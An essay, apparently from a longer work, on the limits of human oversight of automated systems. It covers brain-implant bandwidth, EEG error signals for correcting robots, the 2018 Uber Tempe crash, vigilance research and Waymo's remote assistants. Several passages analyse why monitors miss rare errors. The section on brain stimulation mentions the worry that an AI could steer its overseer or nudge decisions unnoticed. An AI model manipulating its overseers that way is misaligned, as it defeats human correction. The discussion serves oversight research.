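Speech implants read signals from the brain areas that control the lips, tongue and larynx. A person who can no longer speak tries to say a sentence, and software works out the words. Brown University (2023) reported that a woman with ALS reached 62 words per minute this way. Casey Harrell, who has the same disease, talked through his implant for more than 248 hours, with an accuracy of up to 97%, according to Brown University's *Brain-computer interface allows man with ALS to ‘speak’ again* (2024). HotHardware's *Researchers Develop Brain-Computer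 Interface That Turns Inner Thoughts To Speech* gives his average as 32 words per minute. *Neuroscientists are racing to turn brain waves into speech* (2025) describes a third system, with a median of 47.5 words per minute, whose developers had cut the delay before the voice came out from eight seconds to one. Natural speech runs at up to 150 or 200 words per minute, according to the surgeon Edward Chang, quoted by UCSF (2021).

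Neuralink is running a speech trial too, and one participant has used his implant to phone his wife. The company has given no figures for how accurately it decodes his speech, as the Ukrainian outlet РБК-Україна notes in *Управління iPhone силою думки*.

Merge Labs has announced an approach but no working device. It wants to reach neurons with molecules and ultrasound instead of electrodes, without putting anything inside the brain tissue, according to Hypebeast's *OpenAI Leads $252 Million USD Bet on Sam Atlamn's Merge Labs*. Medical uses would come first and consumer products later, over decades. Merge Labs has no control rate to compare with Neuralink's.

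### Ten bits per second

Neuralink's fastest participants are about as fast as a person with a mouse, possibly because the same human limit applies to both. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, biologists at Caltech, argue in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025) that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second in almost any task.

They count how many different things a person could have done in a given time, giving less weight to predictable actions. An expert typist writes 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. Because English is so predictable, each character carries only about one bit of information, and the typist produces about 10 bits per second.

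Finger speed might explain why typing is slow, so Zheng and Meister also consider people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded. The solver studies the cube, puts on the blindfold and then turns the faces from memory. A cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. A champion took this in within about 5.5 seconds, before making any turns, which is a rate of about 12 bits per second. By contrast, they estimate that the senses take in around a billion bits per second.

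Speech implants fall below this range. At five characters per word and one bit per character, 62 words per minute is about 5 bits per second, and Harrell's 32 words per minute is under 3. Better decoders could therefore still greatly help people who have lost their speech by bringing them up to the ordinary human rate, but exceeding that rate is a different goal.

People have drawn opposite conclusions about implants from the estimate. The investment firm Social Capital compares the brain to a house with a fibre-optic connection whose owner can reply only by dial-up modem, and concludes that people need an upgrade. Zheng and Meister expect that someone with a Neuralink implant would still communicate at about 10 bits per second, and suggest that a telephone would work just as well. They disagree about whether the bottleneck is the body or thought. The cube is evidence that it is thought,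 because the solver did not need his hands to memorise it.

The implant's radio doesn't limit its users either. ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?* calculates that the radio can send about 100,000 times more data than the roughly 10 bits per second that the first participant achieved. Paradromics' *Think Fast* claims more than 200 bits per second for a rival implant, but that figure comes from a benchmark of the device and doesn't measure how fast a person can control a computer.

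In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, from 2024, Musk predicted that brain implants would reach 100 bits per second, then a thousand, and perhaps a megabit per second within five years. The best rate in a 2017 study was 3.7 bits per second, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. The record has roughly tripled in the nine years since, though on different tasks. Reaching a megabit per second by 2029 would require a further increase of about 88,000-fold.

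The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski argue in *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* (2025) that the estimate is too low because it leaves out most of what the nervous system does to control the body. A person carrying a full cup across a room, for example, constantly adjusts her grip and balance without deciding to. This is a good objection to a claim about the whole brain, and it gives some hope to people who want to control a robotic hand with many joints. It offers less hope for the merge, because deciding whether a contractor should wait for her money is the slow, deliberate kind of activity that Zheng and Meister measured.

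### Detecting that someone has noticed a mistake

An overseer's main task is to notice mistakes. When a person notices one, her brain produces a small electrical response called an error-related potential. An EEG (electroencephalography) cap, which measures voltages on the scalp, can detect this response without surgery.

Suppose the clerk wears such a cap while a robot sorts post into two trays, one for invoices and one for everything else. The robot reaches for a tray, and a computer records when the robot's choice becomes visible. If the choice is wrong and she notices, a region in the middle of her frontal lobes responds. The voltage near the top of her head dips about a quarter of a second after the choice becomes visible, rises, and then dips again more slowly. The response is over in less than a second.

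The dip is a few millionths of a volt, much smaller than the electrical effect of a blink, so the computer can't simply look for it. Instead, the computer cuts out the short stretch of recording after the robot's choice, filters it and passes it to a classifier, a program that estimates the probability that she saw a mistake. If the probability is high enough, the robot switches trays.

The classifier first has to learn what the clerk's response to a mistake looks like. In a calibration session, the experimenters deliberately make the robot choose wrongly, so they know which recordings follow a mistake. The clerk has less to learn, because her error response happens by itself. *Embracing Trustworthy Brain-Agent Collaboration as Paradigm Extension for Intelligent Assistive Technologies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that between 15% and 30% of people never gain reliable control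 of a brain interface despite long training, but that problem arises with devices that people must operate on purpose.

### Robots and learning agents

Andres Salazar-Gomez and colleagues tried the arrangement in *Correcting Robot Mistakes in Real Time Using EEG Signals* (2017). Untrained volunteers watched a robot called Baxter choose between two objects, and the robot changed its choice when the classifier detected an error. Sometimes the classifier was wrong, so the robot stuck with a bad choice or abandoned a good one. The volunteers' brains then responded to this new mistake too. In a later analysis, the researchers made the classification much more accurate by including this second response.

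Knowing that one choice is wrong is enough to identify the right one when there are two objects, but not when there are three. Joseph DelPreto and colleagues addressed this problem in *Plug-and-Play Supervisory Control Using Muscle and Brain Signals* (2018), in which seven untrained people supervised a robot that aimed a drill at one of three targets. The supervisor's error response stopped the robot. The supervisor then moved a hand to the left or right, and sensors on the forearm detected the gesture and redirected the drill. The rate at which the robot chose the correct target rose from 70% to more than 97%. The gesture must have accounted for a good part of this gain, since it was the only signal that indicated where the drill should go.

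The signal can also train a software agent. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning Agent with EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback* (2020), Duo Xu and colleagues had people watch an agent learn to play simple navigation games. The agent learned by reinforcement, trying actions and coming to prefer those that earned a reward. When the classifier detected an error response, the agent treated its last move as bad, which helped it learn faster. A classifier trained on people watching one game also worked on new games without retraining.

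In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025), Suzie Kim, Hye-Bin Shin and Seong-Whan Lee applied the idea to a simulated robotic arm that had to pick up an object and carry it around obstacles. The agent's reward included the classifier's estimated probability of an error, rather than a yes or no. The agent performed about as well as agents trained on a detailed, hand-written reward. That is useful where nobody knows how to write the reward, although a mistake in a simulation does no harm, unlike a bad payment.

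### One bad action in a thousand

People in these experiments had plenty of errors to notice. DelPreto's robot started out wrong 30% of the time. A company wouldn't keep an invoice agent that made mistakes that often, so the clerk would be watching for much rarer errors.

Suppose that one payment in 1,000 is bad and the detector is right 80% of the time in both directions. It raises an alarm for 80% of the bad payments she sees, and by mistake for 20% of the good ones. The probability that an alarm is real is then

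(0.8 × 0.001) / (0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.999) ≈ 0.004,

or about 0.4%. In a week of 6,720 payments, the agent makes about seven bad ones. The detector catches five of them and raises some 1,340 false alarms. If somebody spends 90 seconds checking each alarm, the checks take almost 34 hours, which is close to a full-time job. With the same detector and a robot that is wrong 30% of the time, 63% of the alarms would be real, so a device can do well in a laboratory and be nearly useless in an office.

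Half of the office alarms would be real only if the detector raised false alarms on no more than about one in 1,250 good payments. Requiring two detections in a row would help less than it seems, because whatever distracted the clerk the first time may still be distracting her.

A company could instead use another program to pick out suspicious payments and show the clerk only those. If one in 20 of the selected payments is bad, about 17% of the detector's alarms will be real. But the clerk won't see any bad payments the program misses, and it will be better at spotting a forged account number than a payment that is unfair to the contractor.

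The problem matters less in training. An agent that is still learning makes many mistakes, and errors in the signal tend to average out over thousands of reactions. Using error responses to train an agent, as Xu and Kim do, is therefore more promising than using them to guard one that already works well.

### The speed of the link and the supply of attention

Even with a perfect detector, an overseer's verdicts of "fine" or "wrong" need very little bandwidth, which is a difficulty for Musk's hope that a faster interface would help to solve the control problem. Each verdict is at most one bit. When only one payment in 1,000 is bad, the verdict is so predictable that it carries about 0.011 bits on average. An agent that makes 40 payments an hour therefore needs less than half a bit an hour from its overseer, while Neuralink's record rate would supply about 40,000 bits an hour.

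Reading and judging a payment takes the clerk longer than answering. Her time for each payment is *t*(read) + *t*(judge) + *t*(answer), and a better link between brain and machine shortens only the last term. If she spends 89 seconds reading and judging and one second clicking, an infinitely fast link would save her one second in 90, enough to oversee about 1% more payments.

The time between noticing a problem and pressing a button sometimes matters. When a robotic arm is swinging towards somebody's hand, a brain signal that appears a third of a second after the supervisor notices could stop the arm before she reached a button. Most office work doesn't require such a fast response, and even with the arm, the signal saves only the time between noticing and pressing.

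The detector also works only if she notices the mistake. If she is looking out of the window when the agent tries to pay a forged bill, her brain produces no error response, just as it would produce none for a good payment. A system that treats the lack of a response as approval would send the money. Brain links don't remove the usual reasons attention lapses when mistakes are rare, and people may well watch less carefully if they trust the cap to catch whatever they see.

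A person also responds to a mistake only if it conflicts with what she expects. The clerk may be surprised the first time the agent delays the contractor's payment to collect a discount from a larger supplier. By the sixth month she expects the delay, although it is no fairer than before. She may also react strongly to an unusual payment that turns out to be correct. Error responses are therefore better suited to catching slips than to supplying values, which was the harder of the overseer's two jobs.

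### Signals that carry more than a verdict

A defender of brain links can answer that a machine could read more than a yes or no. The same cap might show how hard the clerk is working, or whether she is paying attention. *The convergence of AI, LLMs, and industry 4.0*, an editorial by Asgher (2026), describes a pilot study in which 12 people solved problems with and without GPT-4. When they used GPT-4, they showed less of a brain rhythm associated with mental effort and a larger P300, a response associated with attention. They also rated the work as less demanding.

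This could make silence less ambiguous. If the cap showed that the clerk had drifted off, the agent could hold its payments until she was alert again. Her silence would then be better evidence that she approved of a payment, because she was known to be watching. I expect this would be a better use of EEG than the error signal alone, but the evidence is thin. Twelve people is a small group, and their mental effort may have fallen because the AI made the problems easier or because they stopped checking its answers. Measuring the clerk's attention also doesn't increase it, so if she can concentrate for only three hours of her shift, the agent will pay bills for only three hours.

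Meta trained a system to work out, from magnetic fields measured outside the head, what people were typing. It used about 22,000 sentences from nine volunteers, who each spent ten hours in the scanner. Synchron, which makes an implant that sits in a blood vessel, plans to train an AI model directly on neural recordings. Its chief executive speaks of "abstracting human cognition at its source" in Fierce Biotech's *Synchron and Nvidia set sights on AI model*. If recordings like these captured what a person thought of a decision, an AI could learn much more from an hour of that person's attention.

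At present they capture something narrower. Meta's volunteers were typing, and Synchron's implant can detect attempts to move. Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) write that such systems can't read arbitrary thoughts, or decode deep mental states without a lot of cooperation and training. The person has to form a sentence before a machine can decode it, and a clerk with working hands can already type that sentence. The reply is strongest for reactions that people have but wouldn't put into words, though someone still has to establish what each signal means.

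More powerful decoding can also add to the overseer's work. When a language model fills in the gaps in a noisy brain signal, it may produce a fluent sentence that the person never intended. Chen and colleagues address the objection that this turns users into "supervisors rather than beneficiaries", who must keep checking the output and correct it through the same slow link. They reply that the AI can show how confident it is and ask the user when it is unsure. That should reduce the checking, provided that the AI's confidence reliably predicts its mistakes.

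Neuralink has already connected an AI agent to an implant, in a prototype described in Tesla Mag's *Neuralink : privé de parole, il téléphone de nouveau à sa femme*. A participant thinks "Hey Neuralink" followed by a task, and an agent based on Grok, an AI model from Musk's company xAI, carries it out on the computer by itself. This is a great convenience for someone who can't speak or use his hands, but he now has to oversee an agent that may take many steps to carry out a short instruction. According to the article, his neural signals also vary with fatigue and attention, so the link works least well when he is tired, which is also when he is most likely to miss a mistake.

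### Devices that stimulate the brain

The N1 implant only sends data out of the brain, according to ElonX. Merging a human brain with an AI would also require sending data in, and niplav feared that an AI might steer its overseer through that channel.

In 2021 Neuralink described a chip that can both record and stimulate through 1,024 electrodes. Its planned Blindsight implant would stimulate the visual cortex to give blind people some sight, and Neurotech Reports describes a new 1,680-channel stimulation chip for it. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* lists the human trial as upcoming and also mentions a first implant in a blind cat. Musk wants later implants to augment "intelligence and senses and bandwidth", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Musk Announces Neuralink With 3X Capability, Teases Blindsight Augment*.

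Doctors already treat some patients with devices that both record brain activity and stimulate the brain. One implant for epilepsy detects the start of a seizure and responds with electrical pulses. Deep brain stimulation, which relieves the tremor and stiffness of Parkinson's disease, occasionally makes patients impulsive or elated, so a current meant to improve movement can also affect judgement.

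In *Cortical microstimulation influences perceptual judgements of motion direction* (1990), Daniel Salzman, Kenneth Britten and William Newsome trained monkeys to report which way a cloud of dots was moving. When the researchers stimulated a small group of neurons that respond to movement in one direction, the monkeys reported that direction more often, even though the dots had not changed. This means that a device can bias a simple judgement by changing the evidence it is based on. Making a clerk prefer one supplier to another would be much harder, and nobody knows where in her brain such a preference would be.

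Devices can stimulate the brain without surgery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point to two headbands sold to consumers as sleep aids, FRENZ and Elemind, which monitor EEG during sleep and respond with sound. They worry that more capable systems could detect a decision as it forms and nudge it within milliseconds, before the user notices the influence. The headbands don't do this, but the concern is what could follow once an AI can measure the effect of each nudge and adjust the next one.

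They propose giving such systems the duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality that a lawyer or doctor owes a client. These duties would be written into law and also built into the technology with a "guardian" model. The comparison with a lawyer is apt because the user can't see how the device interprets her brain signals, much as a client can't easily judge legal advice. A client who suspects her lawyer can think it over and ask for a second opinion, but if a device has shifted the judgement of a clerk who oversees an AI, she would have to rely on that same judgement to notice the problem. Someone without an implant would therefore have to check her approvals.

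## The Uber test driver in Tempe and why watchers miss rare events

An overseer can correct a mistake only if she notices it, whatever controls she has. On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber owned the car and employed Rafaela Vasquez to sit behind the wheel and take over if its software failed. As a human on the loop, Vasquez could overrule the car at any moment by braking, steering or pushing down a red knob, but she was looking down for most of the six seconds before the crash.

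### The last six seconds

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, had the car's sensor data and a video of Vasquez from a camera inside the car. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

| Seconds before impact | The car's software | Vasquez |
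|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down at the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as "other", an unknown object | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
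| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path and holds back the brakes for one second | Looks up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the steering wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The radar had detected her when she was about 350 feet away, but each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of where she had been. It then treated her as a new object with no past movement and usually predicted that she would stay where she was. Uber's engineers also hadn't programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, so the software didn't predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact.

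Even then the car didn't brake. The engineers had worried that false alarms would make it brake violently, so they added a one-second delay in which the software could check the hazard or the driver could take over. The car didn't alert the driver with a sound when the delay began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the crash altogether. The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off during automated driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three.

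Vasquez therefore had to spot the hazard without help. Stopping from 44 mph took 2.1 seconds of full braking, so she would have had to brake about two seconds before impact, almost a second before the software detected an emergency and 1.8 seconds before the alarm. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. Vasquez could have done this, but only by watching the road as closely as a driver would while the car drove itself.

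### One operator instead of two

While the car was moving on public roads, Vasquez spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. She did so 23 times in the last three minutes. On the same stretch of road earlier that evening, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. According to a streaming service's records, her account was playing a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet that operated the test system, but its data showed no such activity. Her lawyers later said instead that she was looking at an Uber messaging program on a work phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

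Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road, and the other used a laptop to record anything unusual. Uber then introduced a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. Vasquez began training as the second person but switched to working alone on 25 October, less than five months before the crash. Other companies, such as GM's Cruise, used two people, according to Fortune (2019). A colleague in the passenger seat might have seen Herzberg, and would very probably have seen the phone.

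Vasquez had completed the same loop 73 times in automated mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. Company rules banned phones and told operators to keep their hands just above the wheel and a foot just above the brake. The camera could have shown whether they obeyed, but supervisors seldom watched the videos, usually only after someone reported a problem. Even so, Uber caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's videos before the crash. She had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

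The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone distracted her. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. In an added statement, vice chairman Bruce Landsberg also accused Uber of complacency, writing that testing had gone so well that the company decided it could do without the second person in the car.

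### Who took the blame

The attorney for a neighbouring county took the Uber case because of a potential conflict of interest in Phoenix. In March 2019 she found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, according to WAMC's *Uber not criminally liable in death of woman hit by self-driving car* (2019). Her office gave no further explanation, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019). In September 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. Safety advocates objected that the case left out her employer and the car's maker, according to Streetsblog USA's *Human Driver of ‘Driverless’ Car Charged in 2018 Ped Death* (2020).

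Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the court that she had "one job and one job only", which was to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyer replied that Uber had sent her out without a second employee and that it "was not a question of if but when" a crash would happen.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how people can misattribute responsibility for an action to someone who had limited control over an automated system. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology. An Observer column on the blog Memex applies the term to Uber's driver, the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of an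 Air France plane. In an earlier conference abstract, which appears in the University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on ‘Moral Crumple Zones’*, Elish writes that the phrase "human in the loop" is reassuring because it implies that human judgement can always overrule the machine, but that shared control is more complicated in practice.

The term fits Vasquez only in part. She had no control over how the software classified pedestrians, but she could have put her phone away, and the NTSB believes that an attentive driver could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The human-factors website Visual Expert objects that the board's conclusion contradicts its analysis, which emphasised how badly people supervise self-driving cars. However, the NTSB says that its investigations do not assign blame, and "probable cause" is not a finding of guilt. Vasquez broke a rule,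 but for anyone choosing a safeguard, it matters more that Uber kept relying on that rule after repeatedly catching people breaking it. A more conscientious driver would still have had to watch a car that almost never needed help.

### The clock test

Psychologists had been studying such jobs since the 1940s. The Royal Air Force wanted to know why people watching radar screens missed signals, and Norman Mackworth built a test to find out. A pointer moved around a blank clock face in equal steps, one per second. When it jumped two steps at once, the watcher had to press a key. This happened 12 times in each half-hour, or once in every 150 movements, and the test lasted two hours.

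People missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second. The miss rate then rose more slowly, to about 28% in the last half-hour. Psychologists call this fall in detection the vigilance decrement. Mackworth published his results in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), which Shalev (2022) revisits in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*.

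The vigilance decrement doesn't fully explain the Tempe crash, because Vasquez was looking away from the road, while Mackworth's watchers were looking at the clock. But the decrement suggests that even an operator who followed every rule would have missed things. The crash happened after 39 minutes on public roads, and Mackworth's watchers had lost much of their accuracy by that time.

Researchers still disagree about what causes the decline. Joel Warm, Raja Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews argued in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (2008) that watching uses up a limited mental capacity. Others think watching is too dull to hold attention, so the mind wanders. The first explanation implies that watchers need more rest, and the second that they need more to do. Some of the decline may come from people becoming less willing to report a doubtful signal as they learn that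 signals are rare, which has little to do with attention and reduces false alarms as well as correct detections.

Peter Hancock makes a more basic objection in *In Search of Vigilance* (2013). He argues that experimenters help create the decrement by making people watch a display they didn't choose and have no reason to care about. A captain looking for icebergs ahead of her own ship may well do better, which is a good reason not to apply laboratory percentages directly to real work. But a test driver's job is more like the experiment than like the captain's job, since someone else sets the task and the driver repeats the same loop dozens of times without steering.

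### When the target is rare

Mackworth measured how detection changes over time. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner measured how it changes when targets are rare. They showed people cluttered pictures, rather like X-rays of luggage, and asked whether each contained a tool. People missed about 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, about 16% when one in ten did, and about 30% when one in a hundred did. When tools were rare, people gave up sooner, often in less time than they normally needed to find one.

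Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff suspected that many of these misses were slips of the hand. After answering "no" dozens of times, a person may press the key before she can stop herself. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), they let people correct their last answer, and most of the effect disappeared. Wolfe's group then used harder pictures, and people still missed many rare targets even when they could correct themselves. An "undo" button is therefore worth having, but it won't help a clerk who never noticed the forged account number.

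Trained professionals also miss rare targets. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped mammograms with known cancers into the ordinary work of a clinic, where cancer is rare, and radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists read the same mammograms in a set where half the cases were cancers, they missed 12%. Boredom with a meaningless task is an unlikely explanation, because radiologists know how serious a missed cancer can be.

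### Why reliable machines get worse watchers

In the clock and luggage experiments, people did all the detecting themselves. An AI usually gets things right, so the person overseeing it may monitor it less carefully, which is called automation complacency.

Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993) gave volunteers a simplified flight simulator. The volunteers steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. The system sometimes failed, and the volunteers had to notice when it did. Those whose system had constant reliability caught about a third of its failures, while those whose system alternated between high and low reliability caught about 82%. The changing reliability seems to have kept people checking.

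In a second experiment, the volunteers had only the gauges to watch, and they caught nearly all the failures in both conditions. This suggests that complacency is partly a sensible way to divide attention, since people turn to whatever seems to need more of it. Vasquez had almost no other official duties, but her phone gave her something else to attend to. An office clerk who oversees an AI agent usually has other work waiting, so the clerk's situation is closer to the first experiment.

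The NTSB summarizes the research as showing that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom fail. The better the automation, the more likely its operator is to become complacent and miss a failure.

A better machine can still be safer, even if the person watching it misses a larger share of its errors. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 payments and the clerk misses errors at the rates that Wolfe and colleagues found. If half the payments are bad, she misses 7% of 500, or 35. If only 1% are bad, she misses 30% of 10, or 3. The company is much better off with the better agent, but it may overestimate how many of the remaining errors she will catch. If it tested her on a batch that was half bad, it would expect her to miss fewer than one of the ten bad payments, when she actually misses three. Uber made a similar mistake when it treated a good record as evidence that it needed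 fewer people watching.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an article about industrial plants and aircraft. She observed that companies automate a task because a machine does it better than a person, then ask a person to check that the machine is doing it properly. Citing Mackworth's research, she wrote that even a highly motivated person can't keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the monitoring, but someone must still notice if the alarm fails. Managers often have operators write down readings to keep them alert, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can do this without noticing what the numbers are. Clicking "approve" takes even less thought than writing down a number, and people who approve many harmless requests get into the habit of not reading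 them. Bainbridge also warned that operators lose the skills they need to take over.

### What helps a watcher

The simplest remedy is a shorter watch. In Mackworth's studies, people who alternated between half an hour of watching and half an hour of rest stayed close to their initial level of performance. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, with a break after two. Two hours is still far longer than Mackworth's half-hour, and the new limits would have made no difference to Vasquez, who had been driving for about 45 minutes at the time of the crash. Staffing one post around the clock takes five or six employees, and alternating half-hours of watching and rest would nearly double that number.

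Uber also put a second person back in the car, which is probably a good idea, though two people don't catch twice as much as one. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Linda Skitka and colleagues had people monitor a simulated flight alone or in pairs. The pairs were just as likely to miss events that the automation failed to report. Each person may assume the other is watching, and both may trust the machine for the same reasons. A second person is likely to be more useful with a different job, such as watching the driver. According to the NTSB, the second operator had also served to remind the driver of her responsibilities.

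A camera can do some of this work. Uber's new system sounds a chime and sends a report to a supervisor when the driver has looked away from the road for several seconds. If it had been in Vasquez's car and set to three seconds, it would have sounded during her last glance three seconds before impact. She would have had about one second to look up, understand what she saw and brake in time to stop. But she had already looked down for three seconds or longer seven times in the last three minutes. The camera would have helped mainly by exposing this habit long before Herzberg stepped into the road, provided that a supervisor acted on the reports.

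Drivers also adapt to being monitored. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, reported on 14 people who each drove a Tesla with its Autopilot driver-assistance system for a month. They learned to respond before the warnings escalated, but they also spent more time on other activities around the time of the warnings. Warning systems will become more common because a 2019 EU regulation requires all cars newly registered from July 2026 to be able to warn distracted drivers. A camera can detect where someone is looking, but a person can look straight at a pedestrian, or at a line of an invoice, and fail to take it in.

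Airports use software to make targets appear more often. It inserts fake images of guns and bombs into the X-rays of real bags, then tells the screener whether she caught them. This approach has some experimental support. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people find rare ones afterwards. But it clearly doesn't solve the whole problem. In 2015 ABC News reported that US government testers had smuggled mock weapons and explosives through airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, although these tests covered the whole checkpoint, not just the X-ray screens.

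A company could plant fake invoices in the same way. If the agent makes 6,720 payments a week and seven are bad, the company would have to add about 740 fakes a week to make one payment in ten bad. At 90 seconds each, checking the fakes would take 18.5 hours. If this cut the clerk's misses from 30% to 16%, as the luggage figures suggest, she would catch about one more of the seven bad payments each week. That could be worthwhile if one forged bill might cost the company a large sum.

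People also watch better if they sometimes do the work themselves. Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Molloy (1996) had volunteers take back the engine monitoring for ten minutes mid-session, and the volunteers noticed more failures after the automation resumed. The clerk could similarly handle one batch of invoices by hand each morning. This would take up some of the time the agent was supposed to save, but it would also help her keep up her skills.

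Uber's most dependable changes were probably those that required less of the watcher. Uber left Volvo's emergency braking on, removed the one-second delay and programmed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changed. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided Herzberg. Uber also cut its maximum testing speed from 45 to 25 mph, a speed from which a car can stop in a little over a second. When the NTSB published its report in November 2019, Uber was testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, with two people in each car.

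## Remote staff for driverless cars and how many machines one person can oversee

Uber paid someone to sit in each test car, which makes sense only during testing, because a robotaxi with its own paid watcher saves nothing over an ordinary taxi. At companies that now carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, the car contacts a remote worker when its software meets something ambiguous. Nobody has to stare at a machine that almost never fails, so lapses of attention matter less. One person can also serve many cars, although how many depends on how often the cars need help and whether they need it at the same time.

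### How a robotaxi gets help

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, described how its remote assistants work in a letter to Senator Edward Markey in February 2026. If a lorry is blocking half the street, for example, the car's software might send a request for advice, which it sometimes does even when it could confidently proceed. The request goes to an available assistant who has passed a test for that kind of question and who might suggest a path around the lorry. An answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average. The car keeps making its own decisions while it waits, usually resolves the question before the answer arrives, and can reject the advice. The assistant then returns to a common pool and takes the next request, probably from a different car.

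Waymo's remote assistants can't steer, brake or accelerate its cars. Their work ranges from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting routes past obstacles, while a senior team in the United States deals with collisions, police and towing. That team has one tool that comes close to driving: it prompts a car stopped on a fast road to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph. Waymo had never used it outside training. Tesla's staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph as a last resort.

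A driverless car's software determines when to request help from a remote assistant. The car doesn't need approval for most of what it does, and nobody stands ready to veto its actions. If the software makes a mistake with high confidence, it sends no request, so no assistant reviews the situation.

A remote assistant may also give a bad answer, and the car may act on it, even though Waymo says its cars can reject bad advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites an NTSB investigation of a Waymo car that relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and passed a school bus with its stop sign extended.

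Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants are on duty worldwide at any given time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is one assistant for every 43 cars, although the whole fleet is unlikely to be on the road at once. Filling 70 posts around the clock would take about 380 employees, assuming five or six per post. About half of the assistants work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

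None of the seven companies that Markey questioned would tell him how often staff help their cars. His office argues that the public needs this figure to judge how autonomous the cars are. Waymo calls it a trade secret and says the number of requests would reveal little, because the cars resolve most of them without help. But staffing levels put a rough limit on how much help the cars can get. Seventy people on duty at all times supply 11,760 hours a week, and the cars make about 400,000 paid trips in that time, which leaves an average of at most 106 seconds of staff time per trip. Since the cars drive about ten miles per trip, including empty miles, remote staff can be guiding them for only a small part of the way.

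Companies also seem to regard answering requests as less tiring than watching. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, gives its remote staff 12-hour shifts with breaks, and Waymo's typical shifts last nine hours. Waymo judges its assistants on correctness and handling time, so they have some reason to answer quickly.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but the software sometimes asks a person to confirm before the car crosses. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests for confirmation came in a "concentrated spike" and formed a backlog, and some cars waited in the street for an answer.

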